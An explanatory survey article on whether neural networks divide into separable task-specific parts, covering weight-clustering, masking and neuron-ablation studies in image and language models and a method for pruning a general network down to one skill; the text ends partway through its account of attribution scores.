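# Disentangled and modular neural networks: the ideal, and why real models fall short of it

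## What a disentangled network would be, and what it would allow

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, which are set during training by repeated correction on examples. The networks behind current chatbots have billions of these numbers, and a single network can write Python, answer questions about Roman history and suggest what to cook. Such a network would be disentangled, or modular, if a separate set of its parts did each job. An engineer could then delete everything except the parts that write Python and have a small program that writes Python as well as the large one did, but trained networks mostly cannot be divided this way.

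### Neurons, weights and training

The basic part of a neural network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common one, the ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is called the neuron's activation. A layer is a group of neurons that all receive the same inputs, and its activations are the inputs to the next layer.

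The layers between a network's input and output are called hidden layers. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) pointed out in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that a network without hidden layers has no internal representation. It can only use the coding in which its input arrives, so it maps similar inputs to similar outputs. Hidden neurons allow a network to recode its input in a form that suits the task.

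Most language models are transformers. For each token (a word or a piece of one), a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from that list and adds its results to it. An attention head is a part of a layer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, while blocks of ordinary neurons work on each token's list separately. The term "component" covers weights, neurons, attention heads and single dimensions of the residual stream, all of which are physical pieces that an engineer can delete.

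Training starts from random weights. A loss function turns the network's mistakes into one number; for a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Calculus gives the slope of the loss L with respect to each weight w, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step downhill:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this over a very large number of examples. The loss depends only on the outputs, so two networks that compute the same function with different internal layouts have exactly the same loss. Nothing in plain training favours a layout with the Python in one place and the cookery in another.

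A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French. The network usually represents a feature as a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular weighted combination of neurons. A circuit is the set of features and connections that together carry out one task.

### A test for separate parts

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, describe the ideal by its consequence. If the circuits for some tasks sat in one set of neurons and the circuits for other tasks in a different set, turning a broad network into a narrow one would be trivial, because one could simply prune the unwanted neurons away. That suggests a test. Ablating a component means setting its output to zero, or to its average value, to see what depends on it. Take two tasks, A and B, and a set of components S. The network is modular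 with respect to A and B if some S satisfies both of these conditions:

loss on A with only S kept ≈ loss on A with the whole network

loss on B with S ablated ≈ loss on B with the whole network

The first condition means that S is enough for A, and the second means that B needs nothing in S. Neither condition is useful alone, because the whole network meets the first and the empty set meets the second.

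This leaves open how large a rise in loss still counts as survival, and whether the network may be trained briefly after the cut to repair itself. Both conditions can also hold while S contains a spare copy of B, since ablating S leaves the other copy working. Anyone who wants to remove B must therefore check a third condition, that B fails when only S remains and that a little retraining does not bring it back.

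The test is also very strict, because almost any two language tasks need the ability to read words. A more realistic ideal allows a common core. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) describes today's large models as monoliths and proposes separating fundamental knowledge and reasoning abilities from the capabilities specific to a domain or task. The network would then have to be able to do task A with only the core and S, and every user of every version would get everything in the core.

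Michaud and colleagues point out that the size of the core depends on where a model's generality comes from, which may be the central question of the whole subject. If it comes from a large and diverse stock of task-specific circuits, it should be possible in principle to transfer the relevant ones into a small network. If it comes from something more like a single unified algorithm, the core is most of the network and little can be cut.

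### Two other things the word can mean

"Disentangled" has an older and more common meaning in machine learning, which concerns the make-up of the data. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) observe in *Representation Learning* that several causes mix in any raw input. A photograph depends on the light sources, the shapes of the objects and the materials of their surfaces, and a shadow can look just like the edge of an object. They want a representation that separates these factors of variation while discarding as little information as possible, since it is often hard to know beforehand which factors a later task will need. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives the usual short definition, which is that each factor has its own few dimensions of the representation.

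*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) defines disentanglement using the mathematics of symmetry. Its example is a grid world containing one object, which can move left or right, move up or down, or change colour around a circular scale of hues. If the object moves off one edge, it reappears at the opposite one. A representation of this world is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces for horizontal position, vertical position and colour, and each kind of change affects only its own subspace. A subspace may have several dimensions, and the position axes may be rotated to any angle relative to the grid. Under this definition, no learning algorithm can split three-dimensional rotation into three independent factors, because turning a solid object by 90° about one axis and then another gives a different result from making the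 same turns in the opposite order.

A disentangled network need not be modular by task. It could hold colour and position in separate subspaces and use both for everything it does. Bengio and colleagues expected different tasks to draw on overlapping subsets of the factors, and saw this as an advantage because what a network learns about a shared factor in one task helps with the next. Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) adds that a learner could quickly pick out the few factors relevant to a new task, which would make the task much easier to learn. The reuse these researchers hoped for also makes deletion hard, because removing a factor that one task uses would affect the other tasks that share it.

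Whether each neuron stands for one thing is a separate question. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a representation local if it uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many elements stands for each entity, and each element helps represent many entities. They saw advantages in distributed representations. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its pattern for gorillas resembles its pattern for chimpanzees, the same change in the weights raises its estimate that gorillas like onions too. With one unit per animal, what it learns about chimpanzees doesn't carry over to gorillas unless the designer adds an extra mechanism. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a local code needs roughly as many units as there are cases to tell apart, whereas units that can switch on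 and off in combination can distinguish exponentially many. Ten units can distinguish ten cases in a local code and up to 1,024 in a distributed one.

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks compute their answers, would prefer the local scheme. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) compares neurons to the variables of a computer program, a comparison that works best if each variable holds one quantity. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons, attention heads or layers.

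A network could be modular by task even if every one of its neurons were polysemantic, because this kind of modularity is a property at a larger scale than the single neuron. Hinton and colleagues made a similar point in 1986, when some readers thought that distributed representations conflicted with the evidence that different regions of the brain do different things. They replied that the distributed patterns sit inside separate modules. Mental images and sentence structures would each have a module, and two different mental images would be two patterns of activity in the same module. They called such representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

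Their definition of "distributed" combines two properties that need separate names here. A feature is distributed if it is spread over many components. Two tasks are entangled if they share components, so that removing one task damages the other or is incomplete. Knowing that something is distributed does not tell us whether it is entangled with something else.

### Spread out, yet separable

A network small enough to work through by hand shows the difference. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which vary independently, each with mean zero and variance 1. Task A is to output x₁ and task B is to output x₂. To keep the algebra simple, the two hidden units only compute weighted sums of the inputs, with no ReLU.

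In the obvious solution, the first hidden unit represents x₁ and the second represents x₂. This network passes the test perfectly because deleting the second unit makes the network fail at task B without affecting task A.

Now rotate the hidden units by 45 degrees, so that they carry

u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

and change the output weights to match:

output A = (u + v)/√2 = x₁ and output B = (u − v)/√2 = x₂

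The outputs, and therefore the loss, are the same as before for every input, so the loss does not lead gradient descent to favor either network. But deleting a neuron now damages both tasks. Without v, both outputs become u/√2, which is (x₁ + x₂)/2. Task A then misses its target by (x₁ − x₂)/2, an error with variance (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, or half the variance of the target. The error on task B has the same variance. Deleting u instead of v does equal damage, so no choice of neurons removes one task and keeps the other.

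The two tasks are still separable, however. If we replace both activations with their average, (u + v)/2, instead of deleting a neuron, output A is still exactly x₁ and output B is zero for every input. Both units now carry the same number, so one unit can replace both, leaving a specialised network half the size. This operation removes a direction in the hidden space rather than a neuron. Tasks distributed across the same neurons can therefore still be separable, and a network can fail the test when the components are its neurons but pass it in another basis, meaning another choice of axes for the same space.

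The example makes real networks look somewhat simpler than they are. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating a layer of ReLU neurons generally changes what the network computes. Activations can be rotated freely in places such as the residual stream, where no such function acts on each dimension separately. The toy network also has as many dimensions as features, whereas large models seem to have fewer, so their features can't all be at right angles to one another (superposition).

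No rotation or other change of basis can separate two tasks whose correct answers overlap. Suppose task A is still to output x₁, but task B is now to output x₁ + x₂. A network reduced to x₁ does A perfectly and still explains half the variance of B, and the reverse is true of a network reduced to the sum. Each task can have its own small working model, but that model will also partly perform the other task.

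### What separate parts would be good for

Some of the reasons people give for wanting narrow systems require only a small model that works, while others require one from which everything else has been removed.

Reducing the cost of running a model requires only the first of these. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chip company NVIDIA, says that a model with 7 billion parameters has a tenth to a thirtieth of the delay, energy use and arithmetic of one with 70 to 175 billion. It argues that agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly to carry out a job, mostly make narrow, repetitive calls, in which long written instructions confine a general model to a small part of what it can do. The paper also gives the main objection, that large models beat small ones of the same generation even on specialised tasks, and even when developers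 train the small ones from scratch for those tasks. If that is right, it strengthens the case for extraction. The best systems in any single domain are currently general ones, as Michaud and colleagues observe, and a modular network would let a small model inherit a skill that it could not easily have learned by itself. The usual alternative, which Stanford (2026) describes, is to refine an existing model with a much smaller amount of curated data, which adapts the model to a purpose but does not in itself make it smaller.

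A specialised system is not always the better choice. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) expects systems that are too costly or too inaccurate in the domains that matter to lose out to better-matched ones. *OS-SPEAR* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating agents that operate a computer, offers some support for this, since specialised agents took the top eight places in its overall ranking. But that ranking counts efficiency, which favours small models, and the more efficient agents tended to do worse on safety and robustness. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding when a system should pass a request on, warns that a domain model may be excellent on familiar inputs and brittle just outside them. It recommends identifying where the small model can be trusted, watching for drift, and keeping a route to a broader model or a person. It also warns that pruning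 can do harm even when the average loss of accuracy is tiny, if the loss falls on rare, high-severity cases.

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that very advanced AI could take the form of many services that perform bounded tasks, including developing new services, instead of one all-purpose agent. Michaud and colleagues draw on this idea when they suggest that an ecosystem of narrow tools might reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because acting autonomously in the world takes a wide range of skills. This argument only works if the narrow tools actually lack the skills they appear to lack.

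Drexler's own position is less demanding. He grants that tight limits on knowledge could restrict what a system can do, but he holds that a bounded task does not require such limits. In his example, a machine translator has to know about sports, technical subjects and human motives, and it translates better the more it knows, but all it does is turn one string of text into another. He expects the best division of expertise among modules to be soft and overlapping, with efficiency as the aim. His later essay *Orchestrating Intelligence* points to Biomni, a system from a Stanford group in which one language model coordinates 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Such a system has a generalist model at its centre and can work well without anyone removing anything from a network.

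Some kinds of verification need only a small model that works, while others need evidence that the model lacks other abilities. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), a book that argues for moving beyond narrow systems, concedes that engineers can test a narrow system in isolation, certify its behaviour on inputs like its training data, and replace it without redesigning everything around it. But a claim that a model cannot do something else fails if any of that ability is left over. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, attributes much of the safety benefit of narrow AI to the work of building it: developers have to specify the task precisely enough to measure, inspect the training data and check errors against the truth. It also acknowledges that narrow tools in criminal justice have a poor record. If developers pruned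 a general model instead of building a narrow one, most of this work would still have to be done afterwards.

Removing dangerous knowledge is the clearest case for the stricter standard. Michaud and colleagues list as one advantage of narrow systems that they may have fewer capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A coding model that answers questions about pathogens badly has not lost that capability if brief retraining restores the answers. Good performance on coding does not show whether the capability is gone. In their experiments with handwritten digits and language models, Michaud and colleagues measured only the skill they were trying to keep, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

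Finally, a supplier with a modular network could give each customer a different set of abilities from one training run. The nearest existing practice is to train several small models. The *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* paper recommends this for different routines within an agent, and for keeping up with local regulation in particular markets. Traces of a withheld skill do little harm if the supplier withholds it for reasons of price or tidiness, but the skill must be removed completely if the reason is safety and the customer receives the weights and can continue training them.

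## Tests of whether trained networks divide into functional parts

Researchers have tested how close trained networks come to this ideal, but their tests measure different things. Some look only at how neurons are connected, some search for the weights that one task needs, and others delete neurons and record which abilities get worse. A network can do well on one test and badly on another. Two groups of neurons with few connections between them may perform the same function. A task may have many weights that only it uses but still depend on weights it shares with other tasks. A skill may also survive the deletion of its weights because the network has duplicate weights that perform it.

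### Clusters in the wiring

The simplest test ignores what the network does. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated each network as a graph whose points are neurons and whose links are as strong as the absolute values of the weights. A standard clustering algorithm then sorted the neurons into k groups so that strong links mostly fell inside a group. Their score for the result is the normalised cut:

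n-cut = W(X₁, rest)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest)/vol(Xₖ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum, over the neurons in the group, of the strengths of all the links attached to each one. Dividing the score by k gives the average share of a group's link strength that leads out of it. A network made of k disconnected pieces scores 0. Most of the experiments used 12 groups. If neurons were sorted at random into 12 equal groups, about eleven twelfths of a group's link strength would lead out of it, giving a score of about 11.

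A low score alone proves little, because a network with a few large weights and many tiny ones is easier to divide no matter how the weights are arranged. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer, usually 50 times, and clustered each shuffled copy the same way. If the trained network scores lower than all its copies, its low score must depend on the arrangement of the weights as well as their sizes.

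Their basic networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned to classify either MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). After pruning removed 90% of the weights, all five networks on each dataset scored slightly lower than all their shuffled copies. The MNIST networks averaged 8.88 against 9.18 for the shuffled copies, which means that 74% of a group's link strength led outside the group instead of 77%. The Fashion-MNIST networks averaged 8.69 against 9.03. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, widened the gap on MNIST to 8.35 against 9.25. Networks trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights were instead far less clustered than their shuffled copies.

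*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the 2021 paper, found larger differences between datasets. It used four groups and 320 shuffles. Without dropout, all ten Fashion-MNIST networks and seven of the ten MNIST networks were more clustered than all their shuffles, but this was true of only one of the ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. Five of the CIFAR-10 networks were less clustered than all their shuffles. The CIFAR-10 networks had not learned their task well, with a test accuracy of about 42%. In the 2021 paper, a larger image network reached about 90% on CIFAR-10, but it was reliably more clustered than its shuffles only after training with dropout and then pruning.

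The earlier version also called the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Its figures support this, since about half of a group's link strength led outside the group even with only four groups. The same is true of the larger networks Filan and colleagues tested, which other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. All six scored lower than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but for ResNet-50 this statistically reliable difference was negligible in practice. The network scored 4.125 and its shuffles 4.185, which means that 34.4% of the link strength left a group in the trained network, compared with 34.9% in the shuffled ones.

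Further experiments looked at where the clusters come from. Networks trained on random images with random labels showed no unusual clustering when there were too many images to memorise. When there were few enough, all ten networks trained without dropout were more clustered than their shuffled versions. Clustering therefore seems to accompany learning, but it can appear even when the labels are arbitrary. Filan and colleagues also trained networks on a mixture of MNIST and a second task, counting vertical lines. If each task had its own region of the network, these networks should have been more clustered than networks trained on either task alone. They scored 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. The researchers cautioned that the lines task was artificial, but this was their most direct test of whether separate tasks use separate parts, and the result was negative.

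A network's tasks can also be separable even when its wiring doesn't show it. In the rotated toy network described earlier, every hidden unit has equally strong links to both inputs and both outputs. The normalised cut would not reveal any division, although the two tasks separate exactly in another basis.

Neurons can be grouped by what they respond to or by what they affect. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, grouped the hidden neurons of simple networks using several measures of similarity. Some measures counted two neurons as similar if they responded alike to changes in the input, and others if changes in their activations had similar effects on the output or the loss. Measures of the same type mostly agreed about which neurons belonged together, but measures of different types mostly disagreed. Neurons that respond to the same things need not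 contribute to the same answers, and what breaks when someone deletes them depends on what they contribute to.

### Finding the weights that one task needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from the task instead of the wiring. They trained a network on everything, froze its weights so that it could learn nothing new, and then trained a mask, which is an on/off switch for every weight. Each switch has an adjustable number lᵢ, and the probability that it is on is

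σ(lᵢ) = 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ))

which starts at 0.9. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers on examples of one task only, using the loss on that task plus a penalty α·Σ lᵢ. The penalty pushes every switch towards off, so in the end mainly the weights that the task needs stay on. The switches have no intermediate settings, because a mask that could rescale the weights might build a new function instead of revealing an old one.

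The inverted mask keeps exactly the weights that the first mask deleted, so using both masks tests both conditions for separate parts.

In one experiment, a network learned to add and to multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, with an extra input to say which operation was wanted. In a second experiment, the network learned to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. These were the accuracies, in percent, of an ordinary feedforward network, where "first task" means addition or a + b:

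| Weights kept | Addition | Multiplication | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only those for the first task | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| All except those for the first task | 13 | 69 | 20 | 94 |
| Only those for the second task | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All except those for the second task | 20 | 17 | 92 | 21 |

In a network trained on both addition and multiplication, each operation has a set of weights that can perform it alone. With only the addition weights left, the network adds even when the input specifies multiplication. But the two sets overlap, especially in the input and output layers, so removing either one damages the other operation. Removing the multiplication weights does more damage, probably because multiplication uses 3.8 times as many weights. In an LSTM, a network that processes its input over several steps, removing the weights for one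 operation reduced accuracy on the other to 6% or less.

The double-addition network comes much closer to passing because it learned addition twice, in mostly separate weights, whereas a programmer would write one addition routine and call it twice. To check that their method could detect reuse, Csordás and colleagues edited a network so that its hidden layers could not distinguish the two pairs of numbers, and the masks then showed almost complete sharing. They concluded that ordinary networks develop specialised parts but do not reuse them. Weight sharing between two tasks depended more on whether they had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they needed the same computation. They suggest that this is because reuse requires a network to bring data from different places into the same format, which is hard when the same weights must both move and transform the data.

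They found the same thing in SCAN, a set of exercises in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into a series of moves. They trained a network on all kinds of commands, then trained a mask on examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other commands appeared in combinations. With the mask applied, performance on combinations with "jump" fell sharply. The mask had removed almost half of the output layer's weights for that move. If the network had a general rule for "twice", the mask would have kept it because the other commands needed it, and "jump twice" should still have worked. What people call a single skill may therefore be many narrower skills inside the network.

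The lack of reuse makes deletion less harmful to other tasks, but it also leaves duplicate parts in the network. In a variation on the double-addition experiment, Csordás and colleagues deleted the hidden-layer weights that a mask had selected for one sum and left the input and output layers intact. Accuracy stayed at around 90% on both sums, including the one whose weights they had deleted. They took this as a sign that the network contained several sub-networks that could each do the job. A mask finds one set of weights that is sufficient for a task, but other sets may be sufficient too.

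Image classifiers gave a more encouraging result. For each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a mask on the other nine, keeping the output connections for the missing class. Accuracy on that class fell by 40 to 60% in a small network and by almost 100% in the much deeper ResNet-110, with little change in the other classes. This shows that some weights serve mainly one class, but the errors suggest that those weights could not recognise the class by themselves. Without the aeroplane weights, the network tended to misclassify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds. It had presumably been combining aeroplane-specific weights with a shared detector of blue backgrounds.

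### When the division is built in

In *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules Under Resource Constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2024) tested whether dividing a network's wiring also divides its labour. They built a network from two sub-networks of 25 neurons each and gave each sub-network a picture of a different digit. The network had to output one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether the digits were both odd or both even. In the ideal division, each sub-network would recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

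Each sub-network was densely connected internally, but only a fraction p of the 625 possible links in each direction joined it to the other. A standard measure of how divided such a network is, usually written Q, works out for this design as

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

It runs from 0 when every possible link is present to 1/2 when there are none.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a separate small classifier to read each digit from one sub-network alone. They silenced a sub-network and checked which digit the system could no longer recognise. They also held one digit fixed while changing the other and compared the resulting activity. All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, which counts as very modular. Specialisation rose sharply only when the links between the sub-networks became extremely sparse. The formula helps to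 explain this, because a Q of 0.4 still leaves one in nine of the possible links between the sub-networks, or about 70 in each direction, to carry a one-bit message.

Sparse links also did not always produce specialisation. If the two digits were usually the same, the sub-networks did not specialise, because each digit could usually be predicted from the other. If both sub-networks saw both pictures, the number of neurons mattered most, and the sub-networks began to specialise only when they were too small to recognise both digits. Specialisation could also change from moment to moment, dropping as soon as the sub-networks exchanged a lot of information.

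These results broadly fit those of Csordás and colleagues, even though larger networks in the masking experiments shared fewer weights between tasks, while larger sub-networks here specialised less. In both cases, spare capacity allowed the network to do the same work twice, and nothing in either setup penalised the duplication. This produced separate weights when the two jobs had separate inputs and outputs, and two partly specialised sub-networks when the same information was available everywhere.

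### Deleting neurons from language models

For language models, researchers usually find the neurons that matter most for one kind of text or question and then test what else depends on them. *Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024) applied this method to the language model Mistral 7B and an image model. It found clusters of neurons specific to particular tasks, and the clusters for related tasks overlapped to varying degrees. The pattern of which neurons matter was also partly present in models with random weights. Some apparent specialisation may therefore come from the architecture and the data rather than from training, so a study that doesn't compare against an untrained model could overstate the effect of training.

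The strongest evidence for separate parts comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, covering language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic and code), reasoning about the physical world and reasoning about other people. Each task consisted of pairs of almost identical problems with different answers, such as "the key is" and "the keys are". For each neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two problems by the rate at which the model's preference between the two answers changes with that activation. The product estimates how much the neuron contributes to getting the answer right.

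They then took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The overlap between two tasks averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. When they replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with those from the other version of the problem, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, compared with 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Language neurons were the most selective, and replacing their activations cut performance on other language tasks by 20.4% and on everything else by less than half a percent. GPT-2, a much weaker model that could not do the reasoning tasks, showed a division between language and the rest but not between the three kinds of reasoning.

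This is good evidence of specialisation, but it does not show that social reasoning could be separated from the rest of the model. The method gives no score to neurons that behave identically in both versions of a problem, including much of what the model uses to read the problem. The comparison therefore largely excludes what the tasks have in common before it measures their overlap. Disabling social neurons also reduced performance on other social tasks by only 7.9%, and the experiment did not include a test of the model with only the selected neurons kept.

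Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, got a less encouraging result for school subjects. They measured each neuron's average activity in four domains and calculated each domain's share of the total. A neuron equally active in all four would have a 25% share for each. When the domains were groups of subjects, such as biomedicine or the humanities, none of the 939,008 neurons across three models had a share above 60%. A simple classifier could still identify the subject from the models' activations more than 85% of the time, so the models did carry information about the subject, but not in a separate set of neurons.

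The result was very different for English, Spanish, Chinese and code. Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons were more than 60% selective for one of them, and silencing the 2% most selective for one domain hardly affected the others. In Mistral 7B, silencing the Chinese neurons barely changed the loss on English, but it raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats more than silencing the same number of random neurons did. The typical probability of the correct next Chinese token was therefore about 5,000 times lower than with random neurons silenced.

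Armstrong and colleagues argue that separate neurons form only where the training data was already separate at the level of tokens. Chinese and English text share few tokens, while questions about biology and physics use much the same English. This is plausible, but the separation may be shallow. The Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the last layers, close to where the model chooses a token, so deleting them could remove the ability to write Chinese without removing what the model learned from Chinese text. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports similar evidence from two Llama models. The neurons that mattered most responded to a language whether or not its text was in the right order. Ablating those that responded only to correctly ordered text did little harm and improved predictions in English and French.

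This explanation is also hard to reconcile with the results of Han and colleagues, whose reasoning tasks were separable even though they were largely in ordinary language. However, the two studies used different tasks, one used much larger models than the other, and average activity is a cruder guide than an estimate of each neuron's effect. Armstrong and colleagues' data also leave some room for subject-specific structure, since silencing the neurons chosen for a subject did up to 2.4 times as much damage to performance in that subject as in the others.

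The language of a text can also be a poor guide to which skills share neurons. When Armstrong and colleagues silenced the code neurons, accuracy on school mathematics problems written in English was 16 to 24 percentage points lower than when they silenced random neurons. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) found similar links between programming languages. Ablating the neurons specific to C++ cut performance in Java by 35.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and by 23.6% in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. Ablating Python neurons cut JavaScript performance by 77.6% in the Llama model but had a negligible effect in the Qwen model, so two models with similar abilities can evidently divide them differently.

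How separate tasks look also depends on the size of the units studied. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of single neurons with circuits made of larger units of the model. On average, ablating a task's neurons did more damage to that task than to others, by a margin of 29.7% of the original accuracy, but the larger units showed no such gap. The result also depends on how researchers treat neurons that tasks share. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) looked at the top 0.5% of neurons for each of seven tasks and found that a relatively large number were important for all seven. When the researchers removed these shared neurons, they found others specific to one task. This is a reasonable way to find specialised neurons, but a working legal model would need the shared ones as well.

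All these studies delete a few neurons and measure the damage. They find specialised neurons, but they do not establish that those neurons could do the task alone or that the loss of ability would be permanent, so they do not show that a skill can be removed.

### Maps that go out of date

The components that perform a task can change during training, so even an accurate map of them describes a network at only one moment. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracked how Pythia-1B, a small language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. The model learned agreement early in training, but the circuit for it kept changing. At first, an attention head in layer 15 carried most of the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. Later, a head in layer 13 took over, and most of the neurons that fed the old route or read from it switched to the new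 one. By the end, the circuit contained fewer neurons for the subject.

People often try to change one of a model's skills by locating the components behind it and training only those. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same components stay important during fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples. They tracked the causal effect of each connection between components in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The important components changed substantially, even for a task about gendered words on which the model already scored above 85%. Attention heads changed much more than the blocks of ordinary neurons.

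The researchers then trained Mistral 7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its performance on general science questions. Updating only the 800 components on the map or 800 random ones worked better than updating everything, and the map had no substantial advantage over the random choice. The benefit seems to have come from changing fewer parameters. A larger map did beat a random choice, presumably because it included more of the components that became important later.

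Chen and colleagues suggest that maps remain more useful for factual knowledge, which depends mainly on the blocks of ordinary neurons and moves less. When they made a model forget hazardous biology, its error rate on the relevant questions was 73.6% with the map and 71.6% with random components. The model also kept slightly more of its general knowledge with the map. For the skill of continuing repeated patterns, the corresponding figures were 95.5% and 95.2%. The map's advantage for knowledge fits their suggestion but is small.

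Pruning has the same problem whenever the network is trained further after the cut, because the components that mattered before may not be the ones that matter in the smaller network after training. Chen and colleagues got better results on arithmetic with a map made after an ordinary round of fine-tuning, but they had to do that fine-tuning before they could make the map.

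## Pruning a general network down to one skill

Extracting a skill means deleting most of a network and keeping a small part that still works. Michaud and colleagues tried this on an artificial task, handwritten digits and a language model that predicts Python code. They started with the objection that it might be simpler to train a small model on the narrow task alone.

### Why training on one skill can fail

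They respond with a task called compositional multitask sparse parity. A network may learn parts of this task only when it is also learning simpler tasks. The parity of a group of bits is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Each input consists of m control bits followed by n task bits. Every control bit has its own set of k task bits, and the sets do not overlap. If one control bit is on, the right answer is the parity of the task bits in its set. If several are on, the right answer is the parity of all the bits in their sets combined. The network has to learn from examples which task bits belong to which control bit.

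For a small case, take three control bits, nine task bits and sets of three. Let the first control bit's set be positions 1, 4 and 8 of the task bits, the second's be 2, 5 and 9, and the third's be 3, 6 and 7. If the task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1, the answers are:

| Control bits | Task bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
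| 1 1 1 | all nine | 1 |

Tasks with one control bit on are called atomic, and tasks with several on are called composite. The answer to a composite task is the parity of the atomic answers. For example, with the first two control bits on, the atomic answers are 0 and 1, so the composite answer is 1. A network that has already learned the atomic tasks only has to learn to take the parity of their answers.

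Learning the composite task is much harder without the atomic tasks. The experiments on learning used four control bits and 64 task bits, with four task bits for each atomic task, so the composite task with every control bit on depends on 16 task bits. Knowing any fifteen of them doesn't help predict the answer without the sixteenth, so the loss does not fall when a network is nearly right about which bits matter. There are 635,376 possible sets of 4 bits for an atomic task, compared with nearly 500 trillion possible sets of 16 for the composite task.

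Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on equal numbers of examples of the four atomic tasks and the composite one. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 learned the composite task, typically needing no more than 200 million. When the researchers trained on the composite task alone, none of the 40 networks learned it within two billion examples.

The likely explanation is that the first hidden layer computes the atomic parities and the second combines them. Networks with only one hidden layer did worse, which fits this explanation. They learned the composite task in 19 of 40 runs, and more slowly. Widening the layer to match the deeper network's number of weights did not help (16 of 40). But even these shallow networks learned faster with the atomic tasks than without them, so combining results from an earlier layer can't fully explain the benefit.

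The researchers call the task fairly contrived, noting that a self-driving car does not need to learn from a broad collection of text. Narrow training can also work better than a general model. *Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018) tested a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet on just 52 of them. The network scored 74%, while one trained only on those 52 classes scored 87%. The comparison is a little unfair to the general network, which could also wrongly choose any of the other 948 classes. Still, it suggests that extraction is most useful when a skill depends on simpler skills that a network would not learn well from that skill's training data alone.

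### How the extraction works

The procedure needs a trained general network and a set of examples of the skill to keep. In a simple network, the components to prune are the hidden neurons, each with its incoming weights, its bias (a constant added to its sum) and its outgoing weights. For each component g, the researchers calculate an ablation score:

s(g) = |average loss of the whole network − average loss with g set to zero|

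They measure both losses on the wanted skill only. Because the score is an absolute value, a neuron whose removal would improve performance also counts as important. They also score each neuron separately. If two neurons do the same job, removing either one does little harm, so both get low scores and the procedure may delete both. The duplicated parts that Csordás and colleagues found in small networks suggest this could happen in practice.

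Measuring ablation scores in a large language model is slow, since it takes a separate run of the model for every component. Michaud and colleagues therefore use an estimate, the attribution score:

ŝ(g) = |Σ (∂L/∂w) · (−w)|, summed over the weights w in g

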